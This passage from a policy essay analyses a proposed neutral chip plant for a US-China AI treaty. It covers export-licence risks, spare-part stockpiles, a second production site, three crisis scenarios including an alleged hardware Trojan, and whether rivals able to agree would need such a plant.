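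*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States also sharply narrowed a fast track for approved chip-packaging companies, to stop Chinese buyers from using shell companies in third countries. Both changes applied to companies from a close American ally.

An exemption in an act of Congress would be harder to remove than one in a BIS rule. But when a treaty and a later statute conflict, American courts apply the statute, so a future Congress could override the exemption without the US leaving the treaty. A president could also withdraw from the treaty, as Trump did from the INF Treaty in 2019. The Dutch constitution gives some treaty provisions priority over ordinary law, so a Dutch exemption would be harder to override, but ASML's machines would still be subject to US rules on their American parts. In China the same leadership controls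 the legislature and the ministries, so a statute would add little protection.

The exemption would still be worth having because it would prevent routine delays. A government that wanted to stop the plant would also have to revoke the exemption openly instead of leaving applications unanswered.

### Stocks, advance licences and a second site

A government can revoke a licence much more easily than it can recover a machine that has already been delivered. Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their Chinese memory plants through 2027 as access to Western tools becomes less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They have also spent about two years testing Chinese etching machines for those plants, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (Wang, 2026).

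Yet *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) describes the same companies replacing some Chinese-made tools with ones from South Korea, the US and elsewhere in case US controls tighten. A treaty plant with machines from both the US and China could face the same problem, so its exemption should protect its right to use both.

Supplier governments should license the plant's machines and at least two years of parts before the treaty takes effect. The parts should arrive before either side installs its first verification chip, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke a licence before it is used. Toolmakers could also deposit repair manuals, software keys and drawings of parts that wear out with a trustee in a third country, who would release them if servicing stopped. The US government would have to authorise that release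 in advance under its export rules.

The plant could use its spare capacity to double its output for a year and stockpile ten million chips, initially a year's supply. If demand then grew 3.3-fold, in line with AI computing capacity, the stock would last less than four months. The treaty should therefore define the stock in months of expected demand rather than as a number of chips.

A second site in another country would protect against one host stopping production. If each host had an independent 5% chance of stopping its plant in any year, the chance of both doing so in the same year would be 0.25%. Over ten years, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 2.5%, compared with about 40% for a stoppage at a single site. Real hosts would not be fully independent, particularly if both belonged to the EU, so Austria and Malaysia would be a better pair than Austria and Germany.

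Each site should carry out every step from wafer to finished chip, so that neither depends on the other the way Nexperia's factories did. The second site could make a tenth of the chips in normal times, so that it would have the experience needed to take over quickly. A second site would not help against an American cutoff if both sites used American tools. The members could give one site mainly American and allied machines and the other mainly Chinese ones, but each rival might then trust only one site.

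### Three crises

| Crisis | Chips already installed | New supply | The treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States stops servicing tools | Keep working | Stored chips, and production on machines that still run | Monitoring continues, but a long refusal is a breach |
| The host joins sanctions on China | Keep working | Chips stored in China, then the second site | Continues if the second host stays out |
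| China alleges a hidden Trojan | Inspectors cover for the suspect batch | Other batches continue | Survives a bad batch, but perhaps not a bad design |

The United States might withhold service from the plant by delaying approval instead of openly refusing. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that in the dispute over SK Hynix's Dalian plant, Washington held back approval as a year-end tax deadline for the company's New York investment approached. The treaty should count an application as refused after 30 days without an answer. After 60 days, the trustee would release the repair manuals and the United States would be in breach.

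China should not be able to respond by unplugging its chips, because that would end monitoring over a dispute about supplies. The rule that every new accelerator needs a verification chip or an inspector would put pressure on Washington, since American companies would also need the plant's chips. It would have no effect on an administration that had decided to leave the treaty.

In the second hypothetical crisis, China blockades Taiwan and the host joins Western sanctions covering encryption products. The host's law would require it to keep delivering chips, but its parliament could change the law within days. Chips already stored in China would be out of the host's reach. The second site could increase production, but the extra chips would take weeks or months to produce. The organisation would also need money in several currencies and countries, in case the host's banks froze its accounts.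 If the United States treated deliveries to China as help for an enemy, the treaty would probably collapse whatever the charter required.

The third crisis would be the hardest. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports an extra circuit in one chip. The plant would quarantine the rest of the batch. A whole batch might be 25 wafers with about 23,000 working chips, and some of these would already be in data centres in both countries, because the plant distributes its chips at random. Laboratories in three countries would then image reference chips from the same batch. An altered mask should produce the extra circuit in every chip. If an attacker had altered only 1% of the chips, the laboratories would need to image about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If the Chinese laboratory had destroyed the only altered chip, the other laboratories could not determine whether its report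 was true.

China might want to unplug its suspect chips at once in case they were spying. The charter could allow this if China switched off the accelerators beside them or let inspectors watch those accelerators, so that a false accusation would also hurt China. If China instead alleged that the chips were hiding forbidden training in American data centres, a shutdown would hurt only the United States, so the treaty should require inspections first and a shutdown only if the laboratories confirmed that the chips had been altered. If the result was unclear, the organisation would destroy the batch and replace it from storage without blaming anyone.

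A Trojan in the approved design would be far worse, because the stored chips and the second site's chips would have it too. Harack and colleagues suggest recording network traffic with three devices, one each from the Prover, the Verifier and a credible third party, that alert everyone if their commitments differ. The neutral plant could supply the third device. This comparison would then expose a Trojan that falsified the device's record, but not one that only leaked secrets.

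### Would states that could agree on this plant need it?

To open the plant, the United States and China would have to agree on a host, a director, a design, a budget and monitoring of their own data centres. A sceptic might say the plant would be a waste of money, because two countries that could agree on all that would trust each other enough to accept each other's chips, and without that agreement they would never get as far as a charter.

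One reply is that rivals need a shared interest to make an agreement, and verification can make up for some of the missing trust. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so. They note that better ways of checking missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. Under that treaty, Soviet inspectors lived near a missile plant in Utah and American inspectors near one at Votkinsk in Russia.

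This answers only part of the objection, because the two sides of the INF Treaty monitored each other's factories but did not own one together. Harack and colleagues also mention the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority a few years after the Second World War. But its members were all on the same side of the Cold War by then, so it doesn't show that present rivals would share a factory either.

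A better reply is that trust changes over time. The two governments might trust each other enough to sign a treaty but reject each other's chips five years later, and the plant would be insurance against that. It would be poor insurance if it depended on American licences that a new administration could quickly revoke, so the sceptic is right about a plant protected only by a charter. The case for the plant is much stronger if it opens with years of spare parts and starts by stocking warehouses in both countries with chips that both sides have already inspected.
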